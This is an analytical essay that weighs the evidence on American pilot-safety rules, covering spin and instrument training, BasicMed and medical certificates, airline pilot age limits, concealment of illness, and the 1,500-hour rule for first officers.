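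Aircraft design may have contributed. AOPA says manufacturers largely followed the board's suggestion and made aircraft harder to spin. Smithsonian magazine disagrees, saying that buyers wanted speed and fuel efficiency and that most of the spin resistance in aircraft built before the 1990s was an accidental result of other design choices. *Statistical Analysis of General Aviation Stall Spin Accidents* (Silver, 1976) compared 31 single-engine models over nine years and found that some had significantly higher or lower rates of stall and spin accidents than the group average.

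According to AOPA's *Spinning In*, NASA pilots tried to spin four types of light aircraft and succeeded in 582 of 695 attempts. After engineers reshaped the front edge of the outer wings, the pilots succeeded in only 20 of 445. This research began in the late 1970s, so it can't explain the earlier fall in accidents, but it suggests that aircraft design can prevent many spins.

A design that prevents spins may still not save lives. The Ercoupe, a small two-seater that could not spin, had 10.4 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 1952, compared with 3.0 for the Cessna 120 and 140. Air Facts attributes this to pilots who thought the aircraft was safe, although it could sink fast and hit the ground hard if they flew it too slowly. This could be risk compensation, but Ercoupe pilots also needed less training. The 1949 rule required students to fly 20 hours solo if their aircraft could not spin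 and 30 if it could.

### Could spin training have prevented the accidents?

Most accidental spins begin too low for a pilot to recover. Lowell Foster, an FAA engineer, studied 1,771 stall and spin accidents from 1972 to 1997. AOPA reports that 93% of them started at or below the height of the traffic pattern, the circuit that aircraft fly around an airport before landing. Foster judged only nine of the others recoverable. Skill at stopping a fully developed spin would therefore have helped in almost none of these accidents.

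Supporters of spin training reply that a pilot who knows how a spin begins can stop it in the first quarter-turn. In 1980 a congressional committee heard 16 witnesses on the question, and 13 wanted spin training, including the vice-chairman of the NTSB and NASA's chief spin-research pilot. The committee recommended making it compulsory, but the FAA refused.

Accident records do not show whether spin training prevents accidents. Pat Veillette, an airline training instructor, found 394 spin accidents between 1994 and 2000, 324 of them fatal. Smithsonian magazine reports that 27% of the pilots had previous spin training and nearly a fifth were flight instructors. Training therefore does not make a pilot immune, but it might still reduce the risk. Trained pilots would be underrepresented in these accidents if 40% of all pilots had spin training, but overrepresented if only 10% had. Pilots who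 seek out spin training may also do more aerobatics, which complicates the comparison. According to Flying's *A Spinning Yarn*, the leading causes were low passes and showing off, which have more to do with judgment than with skill at recovery.

Spin training has some experimental support. *General Aviation Pilot Stall Awareness Training Study* (Hoffman and Hollister, 1976), conducted for the FAA, tested additions to the normal training course. According to the NTSB's summary in *Safety Recommendation(s)* (1978), extra classroom teaching, extra stall practice and deliberate spins all tended to reduce unintended stalls and spins. The most effective addition was practice in slow flight while the instructor created realistic distractions. The experiment measured how pilots flew after training, but not how many later crashed.

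Practising spins seems to have had some value. The argument for dropping them was that stall practice could provide most of the benefit with less risk, and later accidents suggest that stall practice is fairly safe. The AOPA Air Safety Institute examined 2,015 stall accidents and found only four on training flights where the crew was known to be practising stalls or slow flight. Three of those four were fatal. One more accident happened during the spin training that instructors still need, but it is weak evidence about the danger of spins because so few people now practise them.

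### Losing control in cloud

A pilot in clear air keeps the wings level by looking at the horizon. Cloud hides the horizon, and the sense of balance is a poor substitute for it. The inner ear can miss a slow roll, and a steady turn presses the pilot straight down into the seat, much as level flight does. The instruments show what the aircraft is doing, but the pilot must know which ones to watch and trust them over bodily sensations.

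*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954) describes what usually follows. A gust or a slight imbalance starts a turn, and the pilot does not notice it or fails to correct it. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the aircraft speeds up. The pilot notices the speed and pulls back on the controls, as one would in a straight dive. With the wings banked, this tightens the turn. The nose drops further, the speed rises again, and the pilot pulls harder. Pilots call this a graveyard spiral. The remedy is to level the wings first, which is difficult for someone who does not know the aircraft is turning.

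Other pilots concentrate on airspeed or altitude and react to each movement of the needle. These instruments lag behind the aircraft, so each correction comes too late, and the climbs and dives grow more violent and may break up the aircraft.

The three researchers worked at the University of Illinois, and a foundation set up by AOPA paid for the experiment. The foundation wanted a short course to teach an ordinary pilot to turn round and fly back out of cloud. The researchers recruited 20 volunteers aged 19 to 60 with no experience of instrument flying.

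The researchers made the task deliberately hard. They chose the Beechcraft Bonanza, a fast single-engine aircraft that no volunteer had flown solo, and loaded it with its centre of gravity as far back as the limits allowed. They covered three instruments, including the artificial horizon, which shows at a glance whether the wings are level. The pilot still had a turn indicator, a compass, an altimeter and an airspeed indicator. Amber plastic covered the windows and the pilot wore blue goggles, which together blocked the view outside but left the instruments visible.

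On the first flight, an instructor timed each pilot from putting on the goggles until the aircraft reached a dangerous condition, such as a stall, a bank of more than 45 degrees or a speed above normal fast cruise. This happened to all 20 pilots. Nineteen entered a graveyard spiral, and the other pulled the nose up until the aircraft was about to stall.

The average time was 178 seconds, a figure that pilots still quote as a warning. Individual times ranged from 20 seconds, for two pilots, to eight minutes, for one. Seven pilots were in danger within 65 seconds, and four lasted six minutes or more. Each time was measured until the instructor stepped in, not until a crash. A pilot with an artificial horizon in a familiar aircraft might last longer, but one in real cloud would also have to cope with turbulence and fear.

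Bryan and colleagues then taught the pilots a procedure in four lessons. A pilot who entered cloud was to let go of the control column, because an untrained pilot tends to overcorrect and the aircraft's stability will usually hold its speed. The pilot kept the turn indicator centred with the rudder, lowered the wheels to add drag, reduced power, and set the trim and engine controls to marks the researchers had worked out beforehand. Once the aircraft had settled into slow flight, the pilot made a gentle half-turn with the rudder, checked the compass and flew back the way they had come. A card on the instrument panel listed the steps.

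By the end of the course the pilots had averaged only two hours of instrument flying, tests included. Each then attempted the full problem three times, and they succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts. In the one failure, a pilot forgot to reset the engine power and lost height steadily until the instructor pointed it out about 100 feet above the ground.

The same people flew before and after the course, so differences between trained and untrained pilots can't explain the improvement. The study had no untrained comparison group, but repeating the exercise is unlikely to have produced so large a change by itself. The final test came at the end of the course, so it didn't measure how long the skill lasted. Another limitation is that the pilots used an aircraft with the right settings already marked.

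Pilots who heard about the project worried that graduates would use the technique to fly through cloud instead of escaping from it. This was a serious objection, because pilots readily misjudge their own skill. The researchers responded by adding an exercise in which the instructor asks the student to fly to a particular place on instruments. The student fails, and so learns how little the emergency technique covers. The researchers did not try this exercise on the original 20 pilots.

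### The 1960 requirement

From 16 March 1960, the Federal Aviation Agency's *Knowledge, Experience, and Skill Requirements for Private and Commercial Certificates* (1959) required every applicant for a private certificate to receive instruction in controlling an aircraft by instruments alone. Applicants also had to demonstrate this to an examiner, who was to look for safe control rather than precision. They had to recover from the start of a spiral and from the approach to a stall, climb and descend in gentle turns, fly straight and level, and make half-turns to within 20 degrees of the right heading. The agency is now the FAA.

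An earlier draft would have raised the minimum flying time for a private certificate from 40 hours to 50. The industry objected strongly to the extra ten hours but generally agreed that some instrument training would help. The agency kept the 40-hour minimum and changed the skills required of applicants. A 50-hour minimum would have made little difference to the average applicant, who already had more than 60 hours. Research at West Virginia University had found that students who used instruments from their first lessons became more competent without needing appreciably more flying time.

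Passing the new test did not permit a pilot to fly in cloud, which required a separate instrument rating. The agency warned that this "minimum ability can be fatal" to a pilot who lost respect for bad weather.

The rule's effect on accidents is much less clear than its effect on skill. The Federal Aviation Agency counted 273 major accidents involving private pilots in 1958, which killed 345 people. It attributed 120 of the accidents, or 44%, to emergencies that arose mainly en route. That group is a poor baseline for a rule aimed mainly at loss of control, because it combines loss of control in cloud with getting lost and hitting things in poor visibility.

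The fatal accident rate for all causes also shows no obvious break. It was 3.50 per 100,000 hours in 1959, according to Flying's *In Contrast to 1959*. Combined with the figures from Air Facts, this implies that the rate fell about 4% a year from 1952 to 1959 and about 3% a year over the next two decades. The rule could have saved many lives without visibly changing that trend, because it applied only to new pilots and many other things affect the overall rate.

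A better test would compare weather accidents per hour flown among pilots who qualified before and after March 1960. The comparison would still be flawed, because the agency announced the rule four months in advance so that students could qualify under the old requirements, and those who hurried to avoid the new test may have differed from those who did not.

Accidents of this kind continued. The AOPA Air Safety Institute found 17 stall accidents on personal flights between 2000 and 2014 in which a pilot flying by sight had entered cloud or very poor visibility. Fifteen of them were fatal. The count leaves out pilots who hit high ground or spiralled down without stalling.

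The argument that a test's content matters more than its existence rests partly on reasoning about which accidents a skill could prevent. If stalls and spins cause 24% of fatal accidents and only 7% of those begin above the traffic pattern, perfect recovery from developed spins could prevent at most about 2% of fatal accidents. By the same reasoning, instrument flying could have prevented at most 44% of private pilots' major accidents in 1958. The true figure is far lower, since keeping the wings level does not help a pilot who is lost, but even a quarter of that would be several times the maximum for spins. The Illinois experiment adds strong evidence that pilots lacked instrument skills and could learn them in a few hours. The evidence that requiring these skills reduced deaths is much weaker, because a pilot in real cloud must still remember the training, perhaps years later, and decide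 to turn back.

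## Medical certificates and the airline age limit

Predicting whether a pilot will fall ill at the controls before the next medical examination is harder than testing how well the pilot flies on the day. Since 2017 many American private pilots have been able to fly without the traditional examination, so researchers can compare them with pilots who still take it. Airline pilots have had to retire at a fixed age since 1959, however healthy they are.

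### The examination and its replacement

A private pilot traditionally needed a third-class medical certificate, the lowest of three grades. A doctor authorised by the FAA checks eyesight, hearing, blood pressure and general health, and the pilot must declare illnesses and medicines. The certificate lasts five years for pilots under 40 and two years for older ones, according to *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots* (Norris, Skaggs and Chidester, 2022). A pilot with a disqualifying condition can sometimes get a "special issuance", a certificate that the FAA grants case by case.

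In 2016 Congress ordered a less demanding alternative to the FAA medical certificate, called BasicMed, which began on 1 May 2017. The pilot needs a driving licence and must have held an FAA medical certificate at some time after 14 July 2006. Any state-licensed doctor can do the examination, using an FAA checklist. The pilot repeats the examination every four years and takes an online course every two. People with certain serious conditions, including epilepsy, bipolar disorder and a past heart attack, must first obtain one special-issuance medical certificate, according to the FAA's *BasicMed*. After that the agency no longer receives up-to-date information about their health.

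BasicMed pilots can't fly for hire, above 18,000 feet or faster than 250 knots. At first they were also limited to aircraft with no more than six people on board and a maximum weight of 6,000 pounds. The FAA's *Regulatory Updates to BasicMed* (2024) raised these limits to seven people and 12,500 pounds, as Congress had directed, and let flight examiners use BasicMed while testing other pilots. The agency had extended BasicMed to other required crew members in 2022. The main accident studies use data from 2017 to 2019, so they do not cover the heavier aircraft.

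### Accidents under BasicMed

*Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots*, by FAA researchers Mills and Greenhaw (2021), compares accidents in BasicMed's first 32 months. The 28,904 BasicMed pilots had 190 accidents, 41 of them fatal. The 95,305 pilots in the third-class group had 486 accidents, 95 of them fatal. The paper's summary gives the size of the third-class group as 110,400 pilots, but this is the number of medical examinations.

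| Measure | BasicMed | Third-class |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 1,000 pilots (third-class: per 1,000 examinations) | 6.57 | 4.40 |
| Accidents per 1,000 pilot-years | 3.65 | 3.62 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The gap in the first row is misleading. Dividing third-class accidents by the number of people instead of examinations gives a rate of 5.1 per 1,000, and adjusting for how long each pilot was in the study removes much of the remaining gap. Chance could easily explain the small differences per flight hour.

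The groups also differed in ways that affect risk. The median BasicMed pilot was 67, ten years older than the median third-class pilot, and 28% of the BasicMed group had needed a special issuance at their last FAA examination, compared with 10.5% of the third-class group. Mills and Greenhaw therefore calculated an odds ratio, the BasicMed group's odds of having an accident divided by the third-class group's, and adjusted it for age, sex, experience, special issuances and hours flown. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio was 1.09 for all accidents (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.30) and 1.05 for fatal accidents (0.72 to 1.55). The data are thus compatible with BasicMed pilots having anywhere from 28% lower to 55% higher odds of a fatal accident.

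These intervals do not include the uncertainty about how many hours pilots flew. Mills and Greenhaw took the hours pilots reported for the six months before each of their last two medical examinations, converted them to a yearly figure and multiplied by the time each pilot spent in the study. BasicMed pilots no longer file these reports, so by the end of 2019 the median pilot's latest figure was four years old. If those pilots had since cut their flying by 20%, their true accident rate would be about 9 per 100,000 hours instead of 7.3.

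To make the estimates more reliable, the researchers excluded BasicMed pilots whose last FAA examination was before May 2012. They also excluded anyone whose last certificate was not third-class, because professional pilots report many hours of much safer commercial flying. Finally, they left out pilots who had no recent hours, reported implausibly many, or qualified under both systems. The 2012 cut-off matters most for judging the medical rule, because it removed the pilots who had gone longest without an FAA examination, and any harm from dropping the examination would probably appear in them first.

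Earlier screening may also have protected the pilots who remained. All of them had passed an FAA examination, and among those who had accidents, the median time since the last examination was 2.9 years. A third-class certificate lasts two years at their typical age, so a typical accident came less than a year after the certificate would have expired. Heart disease can take much longer than that to develop. The study compared recently screened pilots with somewhat less recently screened ones, so it can't show what would happen if pilots were never screened.

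Mills and Greenhaw warned readers not to conclude that no difference exists. Supporters of BasicMed were less cautious when the FAA reported similar findings to Congress in 2023. The president of AOPA said that "BasicMed works and BasicMed pilots remain safe pilots" (General Aviation News, 2023). The FAA also noted in that report a possible increase in the risk of pilots becoming incapacitated, according to AVweb's *FAA Report Says BasicMed Hasn't Raised Accident Risk*.

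### Illness at the controls

That warning fits the evidence on deaths. Norris and colleagues used national death records to follow everyone who joined BasicMed in its first year, along with a random sample of third-class pilots. After adjustment for age and special issuances, BasicMed pilots were three times as likely to die of a stroke or heart attack, though the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 7.8. Their risk of death from any medical cause was 53% higher. Selection could explain much of the difference, because pilots who expected to fail the old examination had the most reason to switch. Less supervision may also have led to worse care, but two and a half years is a short time for that to affect deaths.

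The same study found 36 deaths in aircraft in each group. After adjustment, the BasicMed pilots' risk of such a death was about half that of the others, although the researchers did not know how much either group flew.

Pilots can have a much higher risk of sudden death and still have an ordinary accident rate, because they spend so little of their lives flying. Strokes and heart attacks killed 0.59 of every 1,000 BasicMed pilots each year. If these deaths were equally likely at any hour, one would happen in flight about every 15 million flight hours, or 0.007 per 100,000 hours, compared with a fatal accident rate of 1.6 per 100,000 hours. Pilots can also lose control because they faint, have a seizure or have a heart attack they survive. But even if incapacitation in flight were ten times as common as these deaths, illness would account for only about 4% of fatal accidents. A comparison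 of total accident rates could not detect a change that small.

A newer FAA analysis, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas's *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff* (2023), counted medical accidents directly. It found two accidents or incidents with medical causes among BasicMed pilots from 2017 to 2019, and 15 among third-class pilots. If BasicMed pilots had matched the third-class rate at every age, we would expect them to have had about six.

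This apparently favourable result for BasicMed is weak evidence either way, because there were few medical cases and the flight hours are uncertain. The researchers had to assume that BasicMed pilots flew as much as pilots of the same age with third-class medical certificates, which gave 6.9 million BasicMed hours. The earlier study's accident rate implies only about 2.6 million hours for its smaller sample, which had nearly as many accidents.

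BasicMed has probably not made private flying much more dangerous so far. But medical accidents may be rare partly because screening keeps the sickest people out of the air, so this doesn't show that the old examination was nearly useless. Sport pilots are closer to an unscreened group, since they can fly light, simple aircraft without a medical certificate. Mills and Greenhaw cite a study of pilots killed in accidents, in which autopsies found evidence of more severe existing disease in 59% of sport pilots and 25% of pilots with third-class medical certificates. In another study they cite, light sport aircraft had 29.8 accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with 12.7 for general aviation aircraft. Neither study could separate the effect of the pilots' health from that of the aircraft and how people flew them.

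### Retirement at 60, then 65

In 1959 the FAA barred airlines from using pilots who had reached their 60th birthday, and in December 1999 it extended the rule to commuter airlines. An age limit is easy to enforce and does not depend on a doctor spotting a disease or a pilot admitting to one. But it is crude, because research on ageing finds that people differ more from one another as they get older, so any fixed limit will force some excellent pilots to retire. One group of captains asked to keep flying based on extensive medical and psychological tests.

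The Senate asked the FAA for evidence, and the agency's researchers looked at accidents on airline and charter flights from 1988 to 1997. *Pilot Age and Accident Rates Report 3* (Broach, Joseph and Schroeder, 2003) covered pilots who held both an airline transport certificate and a first-class medical certificate. Accident rates followed a shallow U shape, higher for the youngest and oldest pilots. The difference in accident rate between pilots aged 60 to 63 and those in their late fifties was not statistically significant.

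*Pilot Age and Accident Rates Report 4*, by the same team, widened the group to include pilots with commercial certificates or second-class medical certificates. The U shape remained, but this time pilots aged 60 to 63 had a significantly higher accident rate than those in their late fifties.

These results are compatible. The second group included everyone eligible for the first, so either the extra pilots had a steeper rise in risk after 60 or the larger sample made a similar rise easier to detect. The type of flying is probably part of the explanation. Pilots over 60 could not work for the major airlines, so those still in the data would mostly have flown charter or commuter services, often in smaller aircraft. Many of the younger pilots flew airliners, which have fewer accidents whatever the pilot's age. The researchers recommended asking pilots how many of their hours fell under each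 set of flight rules, which would have helped separate the effects of age and job.

The age limit prevented the most useful comparison, between airline pilots just below 60 and those just above it. An earlier study found no sign that accident rates rose as airline pilots approached 60, but it did not examine first-class certificate holders older than 59.

Congress raised the limit to 65 in December 2007, a year after the international limit rose to 65. The House voted in 2023 to raise it to 67, but the law Congress passed in 2024 left it at 65. Supporters of a higher limit want to keep experienced crews and ease pilot shortages. Pilots' unions have opposed an increase, partly because the international limit would still keep older pilots off most foreign routes.

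Airline accidents are now so rare that accident records are unlikely to settle the argument over the age limit. Figures for private pilots suggest that risk rises gradually with age, with no obvious point at which to set a limit. Among third-class certificate holders, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas found 5.3 accidents and incidents involving human error per 100,000 hours for pilots in their fifties, 5.9 in their sixties and 7.9 in their seventies. An airline crew has a second pilot who can take over if the first collapses, so the greater worry may be a slow decline that neither pilot notices.

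### Why pilots hide illness

Medical examiners rely heavily on what pilots disclose, and an honest answer can end a career. A depressed pilot who sees a doctor must declare the visit and any prescription. The rule can therefore ground pilots who are getting treatment while others hide their depression, go untreated and keep flying. Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026) describes such concealment as common among airline pilots.

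In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots, 28% did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. 54% said they would report symptoms if a procedure protected their careers. Respondents may be unusually concerned about mental health, and some who said they would report symptoms might not do so, but the fear is clearly widespread.

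Hidden illness does contribute to some deaths. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* (Vuorio, Budowle and colleagues, 2018) examined 202 fatal American accidents from 2015 involving pilots with medical certificates. Investigators had concluded that an unreported illness or drug caused or contributed to ten of them. Most of the ten involved psychiatric problems, medication or drug abuse, and four of the pilots had taken amphetamine or methamphetamine. Some of these pilots might have hidden their drug use under any rule, so the figure does not measure how many accidents the fear of losing a certificate causes.

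One response is to make doctors report unfit pilots. French investigators called for clearer rules on this after a Germanwings co-pilot, who had consulted several doctors, deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015 and killed all 150 people on board. Norway has required such reports since 1982 and receives about five a year. Vuorio and colleagues favour mandatory reporting but acknowledge that pilots may avoid seeing a doctor if they expect to be reported.

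BasicMed gives private pilots less reason to hide an illness, since they can discuss it with an ordinary doctor who does not send the details to the FAA. But it also gives pilots who expect to be refused an FAA medical certificate a reason not to apply for one, because a pilot whose latest application was denied can't use BasicMed.

American lawmakers are trying to change the rules so that pilots lose less by disclosing health problems, much as other aviation programmes protect people who report their own mistakes. The Senate unanimously passed two bills on 25 September 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*). The John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act would speed up the FAA's decisions on mental health cases, give its medical office more money and carry out the recommendations of an expert committee. The Aviation Medication Transparency Act would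 require a clear list of the medicines pilots may take. Each bill still needed House approval and the president's signature to become law.

The first bill would give the FAA 18 months to revise its rules, according to Skeete's summary, *John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act*. If the new rules work, the number of pilots with a recorded mental illness should rise at first, even if pilots' health has not worsened.

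## The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

Since August 2013, the United States has required both pilots of an airliner, the captain and the first officer who assists, to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Before that, a first officer could start with a commercial certificate and about 250 hours. Pilots' unions credit the change with nearly ending passenger deaths on American airlines, but the FAA could not find any accidents the rule would clearly have prevented.

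### The Colgan Air crash

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York. The captain levelled off without adding enough power, and neither pilot noticed the speed falling. The control column began to shake, an automatic warning that the wings were close to stalling. The captain repeatedly pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward. The aircraft stalled and hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

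The captain had 3,379 flight hours and the first officer had 2,244, so both exceeded the minimum that Congress later set. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces the focus on hours to a conversation on the cockpit voice recorder. Minutes before the crash, the first officer said she had encountered little ice in the 1,600 hours she flew before joining Colgan. The captain replied that Colgan had hired him with about 625 hours. The victims' families could read this exchange in the published transcript, and they lobbied Congress for stricter standards.

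Investigators found many other problems. The captain had failed several flight tests and hidden some of the failures from Colgan, which had also overlooked his poor results in its own training. Both pilots were short of sleep. The first officer was ill, had earned less than $16,000 in her first year, and would have had to pay for a hotel if she had called in sick before the flight. None of the 25 new recommendations the NTSB made after the crash concerned minimum flight hours.

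A 1,500-hour minimum could still have mattered, because the captain would have needed another 875 hours before Colgan could hire him. It is hard to say whether those hours would have corrected his weakness in basic aircraft control. The FAA estimated that the full set of new qualification rules would have cut the chance of the Colgan crash by about 35%.

### What Congress required

The Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act became law on 1 August 2010. It gave airlines three years to ensure that every pilot held an airline transport certificate. Captains already needed one, so the new requirement affected first officers.

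The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) requires 1,500 flight hours and a minimum age of 23 for the full certificate. A restricted certificate lets a pilot work as a first officer from the age of 21, and some pilots can earn it with fewer hours: 750 for military-trained pilots, 1,000 for graduates with a bachelor's degree in aviation, and 1,250 for those with a two-year aviation degree.

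The regulation also added requirements beyond total flight hours. Applicants for the certificate must fly at least 50 hours in multi-engine aircraft and take a course with 30 hours of classroom teaching and 10 hours in simulators. First officers must qualify on the type of aircraft they fly, and they need 1,000 hours of airline or similar experience before becoming captains.

In its own economic analysis, the FAA estimated that the new course and the aircraft qualification would cost $313 million and produce $577 million in safety benefits. It estimated that requiring the airline certificate would cost $6.4 billion, nearly all of it due to the 1,500 hours, and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" for that requirement. The reduced-hour routes would save $2.3 billion of that cost. If we value each life at $6.4 million, the figure regulators were using in 2012, the remaining $4.1 billion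 would be worth spending only if it prevented about 635 deaths. This ignores injuries and wrecked aircraft, but including them is unlikely to raise the benefits enough to match the cost.

The FAA had identified 31 airline accidents in ten years that the full package of requirements might have helped prevent. Critics pointed out that the first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours in only seven of them. The FAA rated the package's likely effect on most of the 31 as low or low to moderate. It could not drop the 1,500-hour minimum, because the Act would impose it with or without a regulation.

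### The 99.8% claim

By contrast, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American airline pilots' union, credited the law with reducing airline passenger deaths by 99.8% in a statement on the law's twelfth anniversary (ALPA, 2022). Reason's *Lawmakers and Unions Defend Burdensome Airline Regulations With Bogus Statistics* reports that the union, when asked for its evidence, pointed to a chart of annual passenger deaths since 1990. The magazine concluded that the union was comparing total deaths in 1990–2010 with the total in 2011–2021.

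We can reconstruct the figure fairly well. *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson 2026), an article for the union's magazine, puts deaths in the earlier period at nearly 1,100. The chart shows deaths in only two of the later years, 2018 and 2019. If one person died in each, deaths fell from about 1,100 to two, or by 99.8%.

Reason rightly objects that the periods have different lengths, but adjusting for this hardly changes the result, because annual deaths still fall by 99.7%. The choice of start and end dates matters much more. Perkinson mentions two accidents in 2025 but ends the comparison in 2024. In January 2025 an airliner collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing everyone on both aircraft, including 60 airline passengers. Adding those passengers raises the later period's total from 2 to 62.

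| Comparison | Deaths per year before | Deaths per year after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2010 with 2011–2021 | 52 | 0.2 | 99.7% |
| 1990–2010 with 2011–2025 | 52 | 4.1 | 92% |
| 1990–July 2013 with August 2013–2025 | 47 | 5.0 | 89% |
| 2002–2010 with 2011–2025 | at most 18 | 4.1 | at most 78% |

The third row divides the years at the date when the new standard took effect for first officers. No passengers died in 2011, 2012 or the first half of 2013, and the union's comparison attributes that to the hours requirement, even though the requirement did not yet apply.

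The last row uses the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, which counts all deaths, not only those of passengers. Airlines averaged 93 deaths a year from 1990 to 2000 and 18 a year from 2002 to 2010, so deaths had already fallen by about 80% before the new rules. I left out 2001 because its figure appears to include deaths from the September 11 attacks.

The union also changes its baseline. ALPA's *Training Requirements Keep Our Skies Safe* gives the same 99.8% fall but measures it against "the previous decade". Two later deaths would be a 99.8% fall only if about 1,000 passengers had died in that decade. The federal table shows 697 deaths of every kind from 2001 to 2010, even though it apparently includes the September 11 attacks.

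Even a correctly calculated fall in deaths would include many that more experienced first officers could not have prevented. According to Reason, the union's total includes an Alaska Airlines crash in 2000 that killed 88 people and resulted from mechanical failure, and an American Airlines crash in 2001 that killed 260 people on board. Investigators blamed a pilot for the 2001 crash, but he had 4,403 hours. The 2025 collision is also weak evidence against the rule, since a first officer's total hours have little to do with a helicopter crossing the approach path. With so few crashes, one accident can change the percentage a lot without revealing much about pilot experience.

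### Other changes in the same years

Besides raising the hours requirement, the Act required the FAA to build a database of pilots' training records and airlines to check it before letting a new pilot fly. Airlines also had to produce plans for managing fatigue and set up formal systems for finding and controlling risks, and the FAA had to help them analyse recorded flight data. New limits on working hours and minimum rest periods followed in December 2011, according to ISHN's *In wake of plane crash FAA sets new pilot qualification standards*.

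The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (November 2013) required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and other losses of control. It also required better training in monitoring the aircraft and extra help for pilots who perform poorly.

These measures closely match what went wrong on the Colgan flight. The pilots were tired, they failed to monitor their speed, the captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning, and his employer did not know his full record. If the Act has saved lives, these changes are at least as likely to be the reason as the 1,500-hour rule. The union itself describes the certification rules as one part of a package. ALPA's *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety* also credits a joint government and industry safety team that was already working before the Act.

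### The experience of pilots in accidents

Inexperienced first officers may not have been a major cause of airline crashes before the law, since few of them appear in the accident reports. *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, by Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, examined 50 accidents from 1991 to 2010 that led to a major NTSB investigation. Forty-eight of the first officers, or 96%, had at least 2,000 hours, and the other two had 1,096 and 1,420. The NTSB cited the pilots' performance in 34 of the accidents, but not in the accidents involving those two first officers.

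This shows that a 1,500-hour minimum would have excluded very few of the first officers in these accidents at the time they crashed. As with spin training, it does not show how safe the less experienced pilots were unless we also know how much of the flying they did. Suppose they were in a share a of the accidents and did a share f of the flying. Their accident rate, relative to that of more experienced first officers, is then

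[a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [f ÷ (1 − f)].

First officers with under 1,500 hours were involved in 4% of the accidents. If they did 1% of the flying, their accident rate was about four times that of other first officers. If they did 10%, it was less than half. Boss and colleagues did not know their true share of the flying but acknowledged it was probably very small.

The study tried to address this by comparing accidents that involved poor pilot performance with accidents that did not. This is sensible because a mechanical failure could happen to any crew, so such accidents give a rough sample of who was flying. The study reported a statistically significant difference in favour of the less experienced pilots. But it included only two such pilots, and chance alone would put both among the 16 accidents not blamed on pilots about 10% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion.

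Hours at the time of a crash also differ from hours at hiring, which the rule controls. An airline could hire a first officer with 300 hours who then passed 1,500 within a couple of years. The Colgan captain had 3,379 hours at the time of the crash, although he had joined with 625. If early hiring leaves lasting weaknesses, a study of hours at the time of the accident would miss the effect.

One result gives the law some support. From 1991 to 2000, three of the 31 first officers, or 10%, lacked an airline transport certificate. From 2001 to 2010, nine of 19, or 47%, lacked one. Pilots without the certificate may have been more dangerous, or airlines may have been employing many more of them. Boss and colleagues could not tell which, because they lacked figures for the whole workforce.

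The FAA's set of accidents looks different. In seven of the 31, the first officer had fewer than 1,500 flight hours. But the agency had picked accidents that better-qualified pilots might have prevented, so one would expect inexperience to be more common among them.

### Did more hours produce better trainees?

Training records provide thousands of cases, unlike accident reports, because every new airline pilot goes through training. The Pilot Source Studies, a series of university research projects, use these records to compare pilots with different backgrounds. Before the law took effect, the researchers collected data from 13 regional airlines, which fly smaller aircraft on shorter routes. In 2015 they collected more than 7,000 records of pilots hired after the law took effect. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared the two groups.

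| Measure | Hired before the rule | Hired after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight hours when hired | 1,597 | 3,071 |
| Completed training | 93% | 84% |
| Extra training events per pilot | 0.52 | 1.20 |
| Needed no more than a normal amount of supervised airline flying | 87% | 88% |

The new pilots had almost twice as much experience but did worse in training. The last row, which covers instructor-supervised flights with passengers, shows no significant change.

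Smith and colleagues also reported that pilots with more hours tended to need more extra training. Much of this may come from combining data from before and after the rule, since the later group had more hours and more extra training. Before the rule, pilots who needed extra training averaged fewer hours than those who did not (1,439 against 1,647), but afterwards they averaged more (3,103 against 2,896). Pilots who failed to complete training had more hours than their classmates in both periods, while those who needed a lot of extra supervised flying had fewer. In one analysis, total hours and a degree from an accredited flight programme together explained less than 1% of the variation in extra training. Hours alone therefore seem to be a poor guide to how a trainee will do.

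*The Impact of the First Officer Qualification Ruling* (Shane, 2015), an earlier study of a single airline, compared 232 pilots hired in 2005–08 with 184 hired just after the rule took effect. Among those with at least 1,500 hours, 8% of the earlier group needed extra training, compared with 35% of the later group. All of these pilots met the new minimum, so something else must have contributed to the increase.

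The applicants had probably changed. Only 51% of the later pilots in the larger study had aviation degrees, down from 66%, and some had come from careers in law, property or small business. Shane suggests that regional airlines were drawing on a shrinking pool. The rule could have contributed by excluding recent graduates and by leaving a gap of a year or more between flying school and airline training. The training may have changed as well. After Colgan, airlines had good reason to judge weak trainees more strictly. If they did, more failures could be a sign of greater safety.

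A later study in the series, covering nearly 10,000 pilots, found that those with 1,500 hours or fewer did better in initial training, according to The Air Current. By then most pilots below the minimum must have come through the military or an aviation degree. The result may reflect the quality of those routes or the people who choose them, rather than any advantage in having flown less.

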